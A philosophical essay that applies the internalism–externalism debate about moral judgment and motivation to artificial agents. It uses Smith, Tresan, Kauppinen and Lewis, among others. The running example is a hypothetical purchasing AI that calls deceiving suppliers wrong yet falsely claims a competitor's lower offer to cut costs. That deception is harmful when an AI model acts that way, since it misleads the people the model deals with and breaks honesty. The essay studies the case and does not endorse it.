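# Motivational Internalism and Externalism about Moral Judgment, Applied to Artificial Agents

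## What do motivational internalism and externalism say?

Motivational internalism and motivational externalism are rival views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what state of mind people are in when they make them. They differ on how judging an act right or wrong relates to being moved to do it or avoid it. Internalists hold that the two necessarily go together, so anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to keep a promise thereby has some inclination to keep it. Externalists hold that the link is contingent. On their view, the judgment moves a person only if she also has a suitable desire, such as to do what is right or to spare others harm, and she might have no such desire. The argument that made the question important goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century. For most of its history the question concerned human beings, but philosophers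 now also ask it about machines that produce moral statements.

Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of buying parts and tells it to cut costs. A manager asks the system whether it is wrong to deceive suppliers. It says yes and gives a sensible explanation. The next day, it falsely tells a supplier that a competitor has offered a lower price. Perhaps the system judged deception wrong and failed to act on its judgment. Or perhaps it made no moral judgment and only produced the sentence people use to state one. Which description is right depends partly on what is going on inside the system and partly on what a moral judgment is.

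### Judgment and motivation

In this debate, a moral judgment is the state of mind of someone who sincerely holds that an act is right, wrong or morally required, not the utterance that expresses it. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011) make the same stipulation in their survey, *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*. People can make moral judgments without voicing them, and an actor can say "lying is wrong" without judging that it is. So the purchasing agent's answer to the manager is at most evidence of a judgment.

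Motivation is a state that tends, other things equal, to make an agent act. Stronger motives may outweigh it, and the agent need not feel it. This defines motivation by what it does and leaves open whether it occurs in brains or circuits. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* uses a similarly undemanding account, in which a system's goals are roughly what motivates its behaviour, and ascribing a goal to the system means describing a certain pattern in that behaviour. If that account is adequate, a machine can have motivation without feelings.

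It also means that the lie alone proves little. Suppose the purchasing agent can choose between two deals at the same price, one of which requires a false statement. If it reliably takes the honest deal, and lies only when the saving is large enough, it has a motive against deception that the instruction to cut costs sometimes outweighs. Such an agent is no problem for internalists. The hard case, and the one to keep in mind below, is an agent that chooses between the two deals at random and gives no weight to whether a statement is false.

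Björklund and colleagues call the plainest form of motivational internalism "simple internalism": necessarily, anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Later writers have qualified this claim, mostly by restricting it to people who are rational or psychologically normal.

Internalists deliberately claim only that moral judgment motivates "somewhat". J. L. Mackie, a twentieth-century sceptic about objective values, read Plato as holding that whoever knows the Good will pursue it against every contrary inclination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers uniformly reject any claim that strong. An internalist can therefore grant that people often do what they think is wrong.

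Internalists and externalists disagree mainly about whether moral judgment necessarily motivates. Externalists do not usually deny that people who make moral judgments tend to act on them, or that motivation changes when the judgment does. A woman who thinks she must keep a promise, and then decides that helping a stranger matters more, ordinarily becomes less motivated to keep the promise and more motivated to help. An externalist can explain this by pointing to desires that nearly everybody has. Even if every human being who ever judged an act wrong had been somewhat motivated to avoid it, that would not establish internalism, since internalists say there could not be an exception. Most of them mean this as a claim about the concept of moral judgment. Dung treats internalism as a claim about what has to be true before we may describe someone as making a moral judgment, rather than a hypothesis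 about what such judgments are likely to cause.

### The observation internalists start from

Björklund and colleagues note that if a woman tells her friends that eating meat is morally wrong, her friends will expect her to avoid it. If she then orders steak with no sign of discomfort, they will wonder whether she meant what she said. Similarly, a person who concludes while deliberating that an option would be wrong normally stops considering it. Ordinary factual beliefs do not motivate people in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection, which does not motivate a person unless she thinks she has the infection and wants to be rid of it (or at least judges that she ought to treat it).

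This is decent evidence that motivation is a sign of moral judgment, but it probably doesn't show more than that. If a man announces that the building is on fire and goes on typing, his colleagues will also doubt his sincerity, because they assume he wants to live. They won't conclude that beliefs about fires necessarily motivate. An externalist can explain our reaction to the steak the same way, by saying that we assume people who make moral judgments care about morality to some degree, so we doubt the sincerity of someone who shows no sign of caring. It is also unclear how widely people share the internalist's reaction. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund asked laypeople and found that their answers gave surprisingly little support to the best-known versions of internalism.

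The observation's weakness is easier to see with the purchasing agent. We can assume that a human colleague has normal human wants, but the agent may not have them, so its indifference is less surprising and is weaker evidence about whether it meant what it said.

### Three claims that do not fit together

Internalism matters to the rest of metaethics because of a clash that Michael Smith made the organising puzzle of his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). In simplified form, the claims are these:

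- Moral judgments are beliefs (cognitivism).
- Moral judgments necessarily motivate (internalism).
- No belief motivates by itself: action always needs a desire as well, and no belief supplies or entails that desire (the Humean theory of motivation).

Each claim has some support. "Deceiving suppliers is wrong" seems like something that could be true or false, as statements of belief are. The doubt about the steak-eater's sincerity supports internalism. And the antibiotic example seems to show that a belief motivates action only when combined with a desire.

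If the Humean theory is correct, a mind could believe that deceiving suppliers is wrong without having any desire that bears on deception, because having a belief does not require having any particular desire. Such a mind would have no motive to avoid deceiving anyone. If cognitivism is also correct, that belief is the moral judgment. A moral judgment could then exist without any motivation, which internalists say is impossible. So we have to reject or weaken at least one of these claims.

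Noncognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs and say they are attitudes closer to desire or disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes several candidates. Emotivists compare calling a person virtuous to cheering for her. R. M. Hare took moral statements to be prescriptions addressed to everyone, including the speaker. Allan Gibbard first proposed that normative judgments express acceptance of norms, and later that they express something like a plan. (Expressing an attitude differs from reporting one. A spectator who boos expresses dislike, while a spectator who says "I dislike this" makes a claim about himself that could be false.) The link to motivation then needs no further explanation, since anyone who makes a moral judgment is already in a motivating state. On the simplest version of this view, the indifferent purchasing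 agent made no moral judgment, because an agent doesn't really have a plan not to deceive if the plan never affects what it does.

Externalists reject internalism, which Björklund and colleagues report is the most common response to the puzzle among cognitivists. Their usual example is the amoralist, a person who apparently makes moral judgments but does not care about them at all. If amoralists are possible, simple internalism is false and the puzzle is resolved. An externalist can say that the purchasing agent may well have judged deception wrong and merely lacked any desire to avoid wrongdoing. Externalism therefore removes one objection to crediting the agent with a moral judgment, but it does not show that the agent has beliefs or understands the word "wrong".

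Anti-Humeans, including Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, hold that belief can motivate on its own. Some think a moral belief motivates the believer directly, while others think it does so by producing a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both groups attribute a failure of motivation to a failure of cognition. They would therefore conclude that the purchasing agent had not properly understood what is wrong with deceiving a supplier, however fluently it explained it.

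Smith keeps all three claims but weakens the second, so that moral judgments necessarily motivate only people who are practically rational. The claims are then consistent, because an irrational person can hold the belief and lack the desire.

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. Realists must be cognitivists, but some cognitivists, such as Mackie, reject realism. Mackie took moral judgments to be beliefs and thought all of them were false, because people who make them mean to describe something that does not exist, as someone sincerely talking about unicorns would. Realism by itself also leaves open whether moral beliefs motivate. A realist externalist can say that it is a fact that the purchasing agent ought not to lie, and that the agent knows this but is not motivated by it at all.

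### Three theses that are easy to run together

Philosophers use the word "internalism" for several views, which causes much confusion. Motivational internalism is a view about moral judgments. On this view, if the purchasing agent really judges that deceiving suppliers is wrong, it has some motive not to deceive them. This holds whether or not deception is in fact wrong, so an agent with thoroughly mistaken moral opinions would still be motivated by them.

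Internalism about reasons, which philosophers associate mainly with Bernard Williams, says that a person has a reason to do something only if some motive she already has could lead her to do it. This view is about what reasons an agent has, whatever it judges. If the purchasing agent's only motive is to get low prices, and honesty would not help it get them, then on Williams's view it has no reason to be honest.

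Moral rationalism is the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so they would motivate a fully rational agent. A rationalist would say that the purchasing agent's indifference is a defect in its reasoning, like accepting the premises of a valid argument but rejecting the conclusion.

A philosopher can hold any one of these theses and reject another. An emotivist accepts that moral judgments motivate and may well deny that reason requires anyone to make them. Someone who combines moral rationalism with Williams's account of reasons is under pressure to say either that every rational agent has some motive that would lead it to be honest, or that morality requires nothing of an agent without one. Even careful statements sometimes mix the theses. Dung defines strong internalism as the view that whoever sincerely judges that she ought to act "has a reason or is motivated" to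 do so, which combines two claims. Dung then sets aside the claim about reasons, which is right when the concern is how a machine will behave, because an agent can have an excellent reason to act and ignore it.

### How philosophers divide

In 2020 PhilPapers, an online database of philosophical work, surveyed professional philosophers on a hundred questions. Dung cites its results for metaethicists, the people who work on this subject. Of these, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism, while 65.35% favoured moral realism and 25.88% anti-realism. The survey's own results page for the question, PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, covers all 1,429 respondents who answered it, whatever their specialism. It gives 41.01% for internalism and 39.33% for externalism. Nearly 12% were undecided. The specialists, then, lean slightly towards externalism and the profession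 as a whole slightly towards internalism, by margins too small to build on. Since the previous survey in 2009 there has been some movement: among comparable departments internalism fell from 34.91% to 29.63%, and externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%. (These shares are lower because they count people who skipped the question or did not know the topic.)

In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 20.72% of all 1,636 respondents, or about 339 people, favoured noncognitivism, and about 586 favoured internalism. So even if every noncognitivist was an internalist, about 247 internalists did not endorse noncognitivism. To avoid the three-claim puzzle, they must reject the Humean theory, soften their internalism or remain undecided about cognitivism. The survey doesn't show how many took each option. It offered only the words "internalism" and "externalism", so people who think moral judgments motivate everyone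 without exception would have chosen the same answer as people who think such judgments motivate only the rational.

All of this measures opinion, which does not settle the question. Just over 6% of respondents said the question was too unclear to answer, and they may have been right. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* argues that the dispute is a false dichotomy caused by ambiguity, because ordinary thought uses two categories of belief, "thick" and "thin". If that is right, "the purchasing agent believes that deceiving suppliers is wrong" might be true in one sense of "believes" and false in the other, and an internalist and an externalist who disagree about the sentence could both be correct.

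## Which versions of internalism allow an AI that is unmoved by its moral judgments?

Many internalists now allow exceptions to the rule that moral judgment motivates, but they disagree about which ones. The purchasing agent picks at random between an honest and a dishonest deal at the same price. Whether an internalist can accept that it nevertheless judged deception wrong depends on her version of internalism. To distinguish the versions, let J(x, φ) mean that x judges that x morally ought to φ, and M(x, φ) that x is at least somewhat motivated to φ. The box □ means "necessarily", ∀x "for every agent x" and ∀φ "for every act φ". In the example, φ is dealing honestly with suppliers.

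### Strong internalism

□ ∀x ∀φ [J(x, φ) → M(x, φ)]

Strong internalism, which Björklund and colleagues call simple internalism, holds that no possible agent judges that it ought to do something and has no motivation at all to do it. The claim covers every possible agent, so a strong internalist can't treat machines as an exception. On this view, if the purchasing agent gives honesty no weight, it did not judge deception wrong, whatever it told the manager.

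The formula requires very little motivation, though. Faraci and McPherson note in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* that strong internalists can answer an apparent counterexample by saying that the person is motivated, but too weakly to notice it herself. This reply is hard to check with people, but one could test the purchasing agent by having it make a million choices between equally priced honest and dishonest deals. If it took the honest deal 50.5% of the time, the difference from 50% would be far too large to be chance. If there were no difference, the reply would look strained.

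One stronger claim is that the strength of the motivation matches the agent's confidence in the judgment. Nick Zangwill disputes this with cases of reduced motivation. Another, which Faraci and McPherson attribute to Allan Gibbard, is that anyone who judges that she ought to act, and is "of one mind" about it, will try to act. This seems to rule out weakness of will.

The formula also doesn't require the motivation to come from the moral judgment. If the purchasing agent avoids lies only because liars lose contracts, it still has some motivation to deal honestly. Björklund and colleagues report that Andrew Sneddon uses similar human cases to object to internalism, since such people seem to make genuine moral judgments but have only non-moral motives for acting on them. These cases count only against versions of internalism that require the motivation to come from the judgment.

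### Outweighed or absent

Philosophers often call the link between moral judgment and motivation "defeasible", which can mean two things. The agent may have the motivation but also have stronger motives that outweigh it, which every internalist in this section accepts as possible. Or the agent may have no such motivation, because some condition on which the link depends has failed. Strong internalists say this second case is impossible, and the weaker versions of internalism were designed to allow it.

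Masking is a harder case. Faraci and McPherson give the example of a fragile vase packed so safely in a box that it would not break if dropped. They suggest that depression might similarly mask the motivational force of a judgment. Suppose the purchasing agent has a learned aversion to false statements, but its developer has added a program that chooses between equally priced deals by a coin toss. The agent would look indifferent in the million-choice test, but removing the program would reveal the aversion. Faraci and McPherson take masking to be a problem for strong internalism. If motivation is itself a tendency, however, a masked tendency is arguably still motivation, so masking would not be a counterexample to strong internalism.

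### Making the link conditional

Conditional internalists add a condition, C, that the agent must meet:

□ ∀x ∀φ [(J(x, φ) ∧ C(x)) → M(x, φ)]

Conditional internalism is the view that anyone who judges that she ought to φ, and who meets a certain condition, is at least somewhat motivated to φ. For Michael Smith and the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, the condition is that she is practically rational. *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* quotes Smith's own, logically equivalent wording, that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational.

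Conditional internalism allows an agent to be unmoved by its moral judgment only if the agent fails the condition. On this view, an agent that meets the condition and is unmoved has not made the judgment. So if the purchasing agent is fully rational and still unmoved, Smith has to agree with the strong internalist that it did not judge deception wrong.

Whether the purchasing agent is irrational depends on what "rational" means. Faraci and McPherson state the condition in terms of structural rationality, which requires an agent's attitudes to fit together. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation, for example, is structurally irrational. They choose this sense because if being rational required being moved by what one thinks one ought to do, the thesis might be more about the word "rational" than about moral judgment. Björklund and colleagues report the same worry about conditional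 internalism in general. If C(x) just means "x is the sort of agent whose moral judgments motivate it", the formula is trivially true.

The purchasing agent does not look obviously incoherent. A severely depressed person may be unable to act on almost any of her judgments, which suggests a general fault, but the purchasing agent plans well and reliably gets low prices. The only sign of irrationality is that it is unmoved by this one judgment, and whether that is irrational is what is in dispute. The content of the judgment also matters, because Faraci and McPherson's thesis is about judgments of what one ought to do, all things considered. The purchasing agent might judge that deception is morally wrong and also that, all things considered, it ought to get the lowest price. Its attitudes would then conflict only if moral rationalism is true, which needs a separate argument.

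Some anti-Humeans, such as McDowell, attribute a failure of motivation to a failure of understanding, and they take the condition to be moral perceptiveness instead.

### What is normal for a machine?

A third group of conditional internalists takes C(x) to mean that x is psychologically normal. Faraci and McPherson trace this version to James Dreier and stress that "normal" is not meant statistically. On this view, we can make sense of unmotivated judgment only against a background in which judgment and motivation go together. We imagine the depressed person as having learned moral concepts and responded to them in the ordinary way before she lost her motivation.

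Faraci and McPherson contrast the depressed person with a man who grows up without the word "ought", joins a society that has it, and learns to use it in conversation without ever being moved by what he says. It is more tempting to treat his statements than hers as inverted-commas judgments, which report what others call wrong. The purchasing agent is much more like this man than like the depressed person, at least if it learned its moral vocabulary from text and was never reluctant to deceive anyone.

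"Normal" could be defined for machines by the human standard, by how most similar systems behave, or by function. It is unclear why a system with a different structure and history should have to meet the human standard, and Dreier's version excludes the statistical reading. Function is the most promising option. Björklund and colleagues describe a related internalism on which moral judgments have the function of producing action, and a judgment can fail to perform that function, as a heart can fail to pump. Machines can have functions too, from their designers' intentions or from the behaviour that training rewarded.

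But this version has an odd result: two agents could behave identically even though only one of them may have made a moral judgment. Suppose the developer rewarded the purchasing agent for giving acceptable answers to moral questions and separately for buying cheaply. If it condemns deception but is unmoved and deceives, it is working normally, so on this version it made no moral judgment. Now suppose the developer trained it to use the internal states behind its moral answers to restrain its purchases, and a software fault cut the connection. It is now working abnormally, so it may well have judged deception wrong. A normality internalist can accept this, but she would have to examine the agent's design and training to tell whether it made a moral judgment.

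### Past motivation and the community

Some internalists require no motivation at the moment of judgment. Björklund and colleagues call their view deferred internalism:

□ ∀x ∀φ [J(x, φ) → (M(x, φ) ∨ D(x, φ))]

Here D(x, φ) means that motivation accompanies, or once accompanied, other moral judgments suitably connected to this one, such as x's own earlier judgments or those of other people in x's community. Björklund and colleagues describe a woman who says that a life of service is good and once lived by this, but now cares only about herself. She seems to have lost her motivation without changing her mind. It is much less plausible that someone who never cared about other people makes the same judgment when she says the same words.

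Suppose the purchasing agent's developer first trained it to prefer honest deals, and a later round of training on costs removed that preference without changing its answers. On a version of internalism that takes the agent's past into account, it may still count as judging deception wrong, while a second system that never had the preference would not, even if the two are now internally alike. We would also have to treat the system before and after retraining as one agent. That is less obvious than it is for a person, because the developer could run both at the same time.

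On Dreier's view, as Björklund and colleagues describe it, an unmotivated person can make a moral judgment if she was once morally motivated, or if her judgments connect to a practice in which moral judgments often motivate. Under the second condition, the newcomer who only learned to talk about what one ought to do might make moral judgments, and so might the purchasing agent. Dreier could therefore be cited on either side of this case.

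Community-level internalists apply the requirement to whole communities:

□ ∀c [W(c) → G(c)]

W(c) means that community c has a word its members conventionally use to express moral judgments, and G(c) means that those judgments normally motivate them. A weaker form, which Faraci and McPherson associate with M. S. Bedke, rules out only communities that have always been overwhelmingly unmoved, so a community could lose its motivation and keep its moral concepts. Both forms allow individual exceptions. Tresan's *Metaethical Internalism* (2008) compares this with money, which exists only because people exchange things for it, though a shopkeeper can frame her first banknote and never spend it.

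To test the view, Faraci and McPherson imagine a planet called Anethicalia, whose inhabitants speak a language much like English and often say that they "ought" to save the dying, but have no motivation to do what they say they ought to. Some philosophers conclude that these people have no ethical concepts. Faraci and McPherson point out that the case is bizarre. Communities presumably talk about such things because they care about matters like cooperation, so it is puzzling that the inhabitants developed this vocabulary, and our reactions to the case may be weak evidence. A population of unmoved AI systems would be less puzzling, because its members could have acquired moral vocabulary from human writing without caring about anything it describes.

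Under community-level internalism, whether the purchasing agent can make moral judgments without being moved by them depends on which community it belongs to. If it belongs with the humans whose language it uses, it can. If its community consists of similar machines that have never been moved by moral judgments, it makes no moral judgments. Björklund and colleagues think that Tresan (2009), in *The Challenge of Communal Internalism*, may hold a stricter view, on which an individual's own motivation is not enough if her community lacks it. Then even a purchasing agent that hated lying would make no moral judgments among unmoved machines. Faraci and McPherson find this implausible for a woman in Anethicalia who plans her life around what she "ought" to do, and it seems no more plausible for a machine.

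### A necessity in the label

All these formulas start with "necessarily", and Tresan argues that philosophers have misread the word. It is necessary that parents have children, because we don't call anyone a parent who has none. But the people who are in fact parents did not have to have children. In the same way, it may be necessary that motivation accompanies moral judgments only because we withhold the label "moral judgment" from a state when the motivation is missing. Let L(s) mean that mental state s is a moral judgment, and A(s) that motivation accompanies it. The two readings are:

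- □ ∀s [L(s) → A(s)]: nothing could count as a moral judgment unless motivation accompanied it.
- ∀s [L(s) → □A(s)]: each state that is in fact a moral judgment could not have existed without motivation.

Tresan thinks the usual evidence supports only the weaker first reading. He compares moral judgments to inspiring beliefs. If Joe's belief that God loves him gets him out of bed eager to start the day, we call the belief inspiring. Joe could have held the same belief without being moved by it, and then we would not have called it inspiring. Likewise, we might be reluctant to say that an indifferent person judges an act wrong only because we reserve the term "moral judgment" for beliefs that come with motivation, even if the same belief could occur without it.

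If he is right, cognitivism, internalism and the Humean theory of motivation can be reconciled without weakening any of them, as long as the Humean theory is about mental states and not about what we call them. A moral judgment can be an ordinary belief that does not motivate by itself, and a separate desire can supply the motivation. The belief could exist without the desire, but we would not then call it a moral judgment.

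Tresan credits Simon Blackburn with the objection that moral beliefs seem to be necessarily moral. Tresan replies that cars also seem to be necessarily cars, yet the object in your driveway would not have been a car if it had come together by chance in a world without minds. This reply seems fair, but it also shows how little this kind of internalism tells us about the mental state itself. Suppose two purchasing agents have identical beliefs about deception, but only one desires not to deceive. On Tresan's reading, we may say that only the agent with that desire judges deception wrong. A developer who gave the other agent more or better moral beliefs would not thereby give it any motive to be honest.

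Tresan has called his position "de dicto internalism", which is easy to confuse with what moral philosophers call de dicto motivation. In Tresan's term, "de dicto" refers to how much of a sentence the word "necessarily" governs. De dicto motivation is the desire to do whatever is right, under that description. Someone can accept Tresan's view and deny that anyone has, or should have, this desire.

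### Intuitions and beliefs

Kauppinen, in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, proposes that internalists are right about moral intuitions and externalists are right about moral beliefs. He compares intuitions to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are the same length. An act can likewise seem wrong to someone who doesn't believe it is. Kauppinen thinks these appearances consist of emotions such as anger and guilt, so they motivate by themselves, although other motives can outweigh them. His example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in an escaped slave but can't bring himself to do it.

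Kauppinen holds that moral beliefs do not motivate by themselves. They usually come with motivation because an emotional intuition often causes both. But people also form moral beliefs by reasoning or by taking someone's word, and then the emotion may be missing. He adds that an agent with a solid grasp of what a moral belief commits it to is practically irrational if the belief does not move it. An agent with a minimal grasp, which relies on other people to fix what its words refer to, can have a genuine moral belief and be unmoved without being irrational.

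The purchasing agent fits this last description fairly well, if it has beliefs at all. It is more doubtful that it could have moral intuitions. Kauppinen allows that people are sometimes inclined to judge an act wrong without feeling anything, but he counts this inclination as a moral response only when it belongs to a pattern that includes genuine emotions. So a machine without emotions could have moral beliefs but no moral intuitions, and internalism would not apply to any of its moral thoughts.

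### Verdicts on the purchasing agent

The table applies each version to a purchasing agent that says deception is wrong. In the middle column, the agent has no reluctance to deceive. In the right-hand column, it has a slight reluctance, which a large saving overrides.

| Version | No reluctance | Slight reluctance, overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Strong internalism | It did not judge deception wrong. | It may have. |
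| Conditional on rationality | It may have, but only if it is practically irrational. | It may have, whether or not it is rational. |
| Conditional on moral perceptiveness | It may have, but only if it does not fully see what is wrong with deception. | It may have. |
| Conditional on normality | It may have, but only if something has gone wrong in it. | It may have, whether or not it is normal. |
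| Deferred, own past | It may have, but only if its moral judgments used to motivate it. | It may have. |
| Community-level | It may have, if moral judgments normally motivate its community, or once did. | The same; on the stricter view its own reluctance is not enough. |
| Kauppinen's divided view | It may have a moral belief, but not a moral intuition. | It may have either, though an intuition requires emotion. |
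| Externalism | It may have. | It may have. |

The right-hand column uses "may" because the formulas state only that judgment brings motivation. Under them, an agent could be motivated without making the judgment. For example, a developer could penalise false statements until the purchasing agent avoided them, and the agent might still have no view about whether they are wrong.

### The price of a weaker claim

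Strong internalism entails each of the conditional and deferred versions, but none of them entails it. These weaker versions are easier to defend because, depending on the version, an unmoved person who is irrational, abnormal, or unlike the rest of her community is no longer a counterexample. But they can't all be ranked by strength, because they allow different unmoved agents. Rationality internalism rules out a perfectly coherent purchasing agent that is unmoved by its moral judgments, while community-level internalism allows it if it belongs to a human community. If the agent is instead incoherent and its community consists of machines that have never been moved, rationality internalism allows it and community-level internalism rules it out.

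Weakening internalism also gives up some of the evidence for it. Internalists start from our expectation that moral judgments will move the people who make them. Faraci and McPherson point out that if internalism is true only of rational or normal people, this expectation is reasonable only about someone we take to be rational or normal. Nobody is yet entitled to assume this of the purchasing agent. Community-level internalism does even less to explain the expectation, because it allows any individual to be an exception. A manager who hears the purchasing agent condemn deception therefore needs either strong internalism or separate evidence about how the agent works to conclude that it will be at least a little reluctant to deceive. If Tresan is right about the label, strong internalism will not help her, because she would have to find out whether the agent is reluctant before she could say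 that it had made a moral judgment.

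## Can a belief move an agent without a separate desire?

If some beliefs can move an agent by themselves, a manager who learns that the purchasing agent believes deception is wrong might infer that it has a motive to be honest. If no belief can, she also has to find out what the agent wants. The Humean theory of motivation, the third claim in Smith's puzzle, implies that she has to find this out, because it says that action always needs a desire and that no belief supplies one. On this view, reasoning can give an agent a new desire only by starting from one it already has. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) defends a strong version of the theory. Many opponents agree that action needs a desire but think that a belief can supply it.

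### Hume and direction of fit

Hume argued that we use reason to learn facts and causes, and that these discoveries don't move anyone who doesn't care about the result. The purchasing agent may work out that lying about a rival offer would lower the price by 5%, but this gives it a motive to lie only if it wants lower prices. Hume concluded that reason is the "slave of the passions", since it finds means to ends that it does not set. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explains that he also rejected necessary connections between distinct things in general. On this view, if a belief and a desire are distinct states, a mind could always have one without the other.

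An anti-Humean can agree that beliefs about prices don't motivate by themselves but say that beliefs about right and wrong do. To rule this out, Humeans need an argument that covers all beliefs, and they usually appeal to "direction of fit", an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Elizabeth Anscombe. Beliefs are meant to match the world, while desires are meant to change the world to match them. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that a pump costs $90, wants to pay $90, and then receives a quote for $100. If it is working properly, it drops the belief but keeps the desire and starts to bargain.

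Michael Smith turned this metaphor into a causal claim. According to *A State of Besire* (2021), he claims that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the believer perceives that it is not so, while a desire that it be so tends to persist. But desires can also disappear when people learn that they won't be satisfied. For example, a buyer may stop wanting a discount once she knows that the supplier never gives one. Other philosophers prefer a normative version, on which a belief ought to be given up when the evidence is against it, but a desire need not be. This version fits the buyer's case better, but it is harder to apply to a machine, because a badly built machine might keep beliefs that it ought to give up.

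### Smith's argument from goals

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, used direction of fit to argue that there is a desire behind everything we do for a reason. In outline:

1. An agent that acts for a reason has a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit. If the goal is unmet, the agent tends to change the world and not the goal.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.
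4. So an agent that acts for a reason has a desire.

A motivating reason then consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the act will bring it about. When the purchasing agent invents a rival offer, it wants to pay less and believes that the lie will work. "Reason" here means what explains the act, not what justifies it. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, illustrates the difference with a man standing on another person's foot. The other person's pain is a reason for him to move, but he may stay put because he wants to hurt them.

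Smith treats desires as dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs, and he denies that they need any particular feeling, so a machine could have desires in his sense. But this makes "desire" a very broad word. Holton cites Quinn's example of a man who switches on every radio he finds and gets no satisfaction from it. If the man doesn't want the radios on, he seems to act without a desire. If he does, wanting something may be little more than tending to bring it about. When critics pointed out that hopes and wishes also have the direction of fit of desires, Smith replaced "desire" with the wider term "pro-attitude". Holton replies that if this term covers anything that gets someone to act, the Humean theory is trivially true. If it doesn't, intentions may be a counterexample, because they motivate people but we control them in a way that we don't control desires.

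Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that a desire is present when someone acts for a reason. They leave open whether a belief could have produced that desire.

### Nagel, McDowell and Dancy

Thomas Nagel used this gap in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Some desires, like hunger, come over us, but others result from deliberation. If a woman realises that she will need medicine next month and buys it today, she wants to buy it. On Nagel's view, mentioning that desire may add nothing to the explanation, since we can credit her with it because her belief about next month moved her. A Humean will answer that she already wanted to be well next month, and that her belief only showed her how.

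Joshua May's "Moral psychology, empirical work in" (*Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, 2012) treats it as partly an empirical question whether a belief about what one ought to do can produce a desire in human beings without serving an earlier desire. The brain's reward system seems to be essential for normal motivation and may be the seat of our ultimate desires. Actions that bypass it include habits and the tics of Tourette's syndrome, which are poor models of moral action. This seems to favor the Humean view, but May points out that it shows only that desires precede normal action, which many anti-Humeans accept. Their view would be threatened if the desires also had to precede the beliefs about what one ought to do, and the evidence he describes does not show that.

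Everyday cases don't settle the question either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Russ Shafer-Landau's example of a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school, and drops out after discovering that she loves carpentry. Shafer-Landau thinks a false belief about her own desires led her to enrol. But she may have wanted to please her parents, or she may have wanted to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like.

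John McDowell argues that nobody can fully share a virtuous person's view of a situation without being moved by it. For example, a kind person notices that a guest is embarrassed and changes the subject. Someone else could report the same embarrassment and be unmoved, but McDowell would deny that this person sees the situation as the kind person does, because the kind person's view of it is part of a whole conception of how to live.

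This is plausible for people who are slow to notice embarrassment, but less so for someone who notices everything and still doesn't care. If the only evidence that he sees less is that he is unmoved, McDowell has redescribed the lack of motivation without explaining it. One could look for independent evidence by giving the purchasing agent unfamiliar cases, such as a literally true statement that misleads a supplier. If the agent missed deceptions that an honest buyer would catch, that would support McDowell's diagnosis. If it caught them all and still chose at random, the Humean description would be simpler.

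Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that the desire helps explain the action at all. On his view, to desire something is to be motivated to get it, so the desire can't be what motivates the agent. If a buyer cancels an order because the supplier is insolvent, her reason is the insolvency, not a state of her mind. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, grants that people attend to considerations like this when they deliberate. He replies that these considerations move them only because of background desires and beliefs, and that we also need these states to explain agents that act without deliberating. That seems right about animals and simple machines, but it doesn't refute Nagel, because the background desire might itself come from a belief.

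### Besires

If moral judgments are beliefs and also motivate by themselves, each one might be a single state that both represents and motivates, which philosophers call a besire. Smith objected that besires are incoherent because a belief disappears when the world fails to match it, while a desire persists, and no state can do both. Holton notes that this objection confuses two contents. Someone who judges that racism is wrong believes that racism is wrong and wants there to be less racism. Her judgment could therefore respond to evidence about whether racism is wrong and persist despite evidence that racism is common.

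Besires are therefore possible, and according to Holton, Smith's remaining argument against them is that they explain nothing that a belief and a desire could not. The strength of that argument depends on whether people ever have the belief without the desire. If a man loses all motivation to fight racism but keeps giving the same arguments against it, the obvious description is that he kept the belief and lost the desire. A defender of besires has to say that his judgment changed too.

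### Lewis's theorem

David Lewis tried to refute one precise form of anti-Humeanism mathematically, in papers of 1988 and 1996. He called it Desire as Belief:

V(A) = P(A°)

A is any proposition, for example that the purchasing agent deals honestly with a supplier. A°, pronounced "A-halo", is the proposition that A is good. P is a rational agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1, and V is how desirable the agent takes the proposition's truth to be, on the same scale. So if the agent is 70% confident that honest dealing would be good, it desires honest dealing to degree 0.7.

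Lewis also assumed that learning that A is true doesn't change V(A), an assumption later writers call invariance. V(A) is the average of the values of the different ways A could come true, weighted by their probability given A. Since this calculation already supposes that A is true, learning A should make no difference to the result. In this respect V differs from a craving, which goes away once we satisfy it.

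The argument then takes three steps:

1. After the agent learns A, Desire as Belief requires V(A) to equal P(A° given A).
2. By invariance, V(A) is the same as before, when it equalled P(A°).
3. So P(A° given A) = P(A°). In other words, A and A° are probabilistically independent.

The equation is supposed to hold for every rational state of belief, so A and A° have to stay independent after every update, but some updates make them dependent. Suppose A (the agent deals honestly) and A° (honest dealing would be good) start out independent, each with probability 0.5, and the agent then learns that at least one of them is true.

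| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| A and A° | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A and not A° | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A° and not A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(A°) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(A° given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

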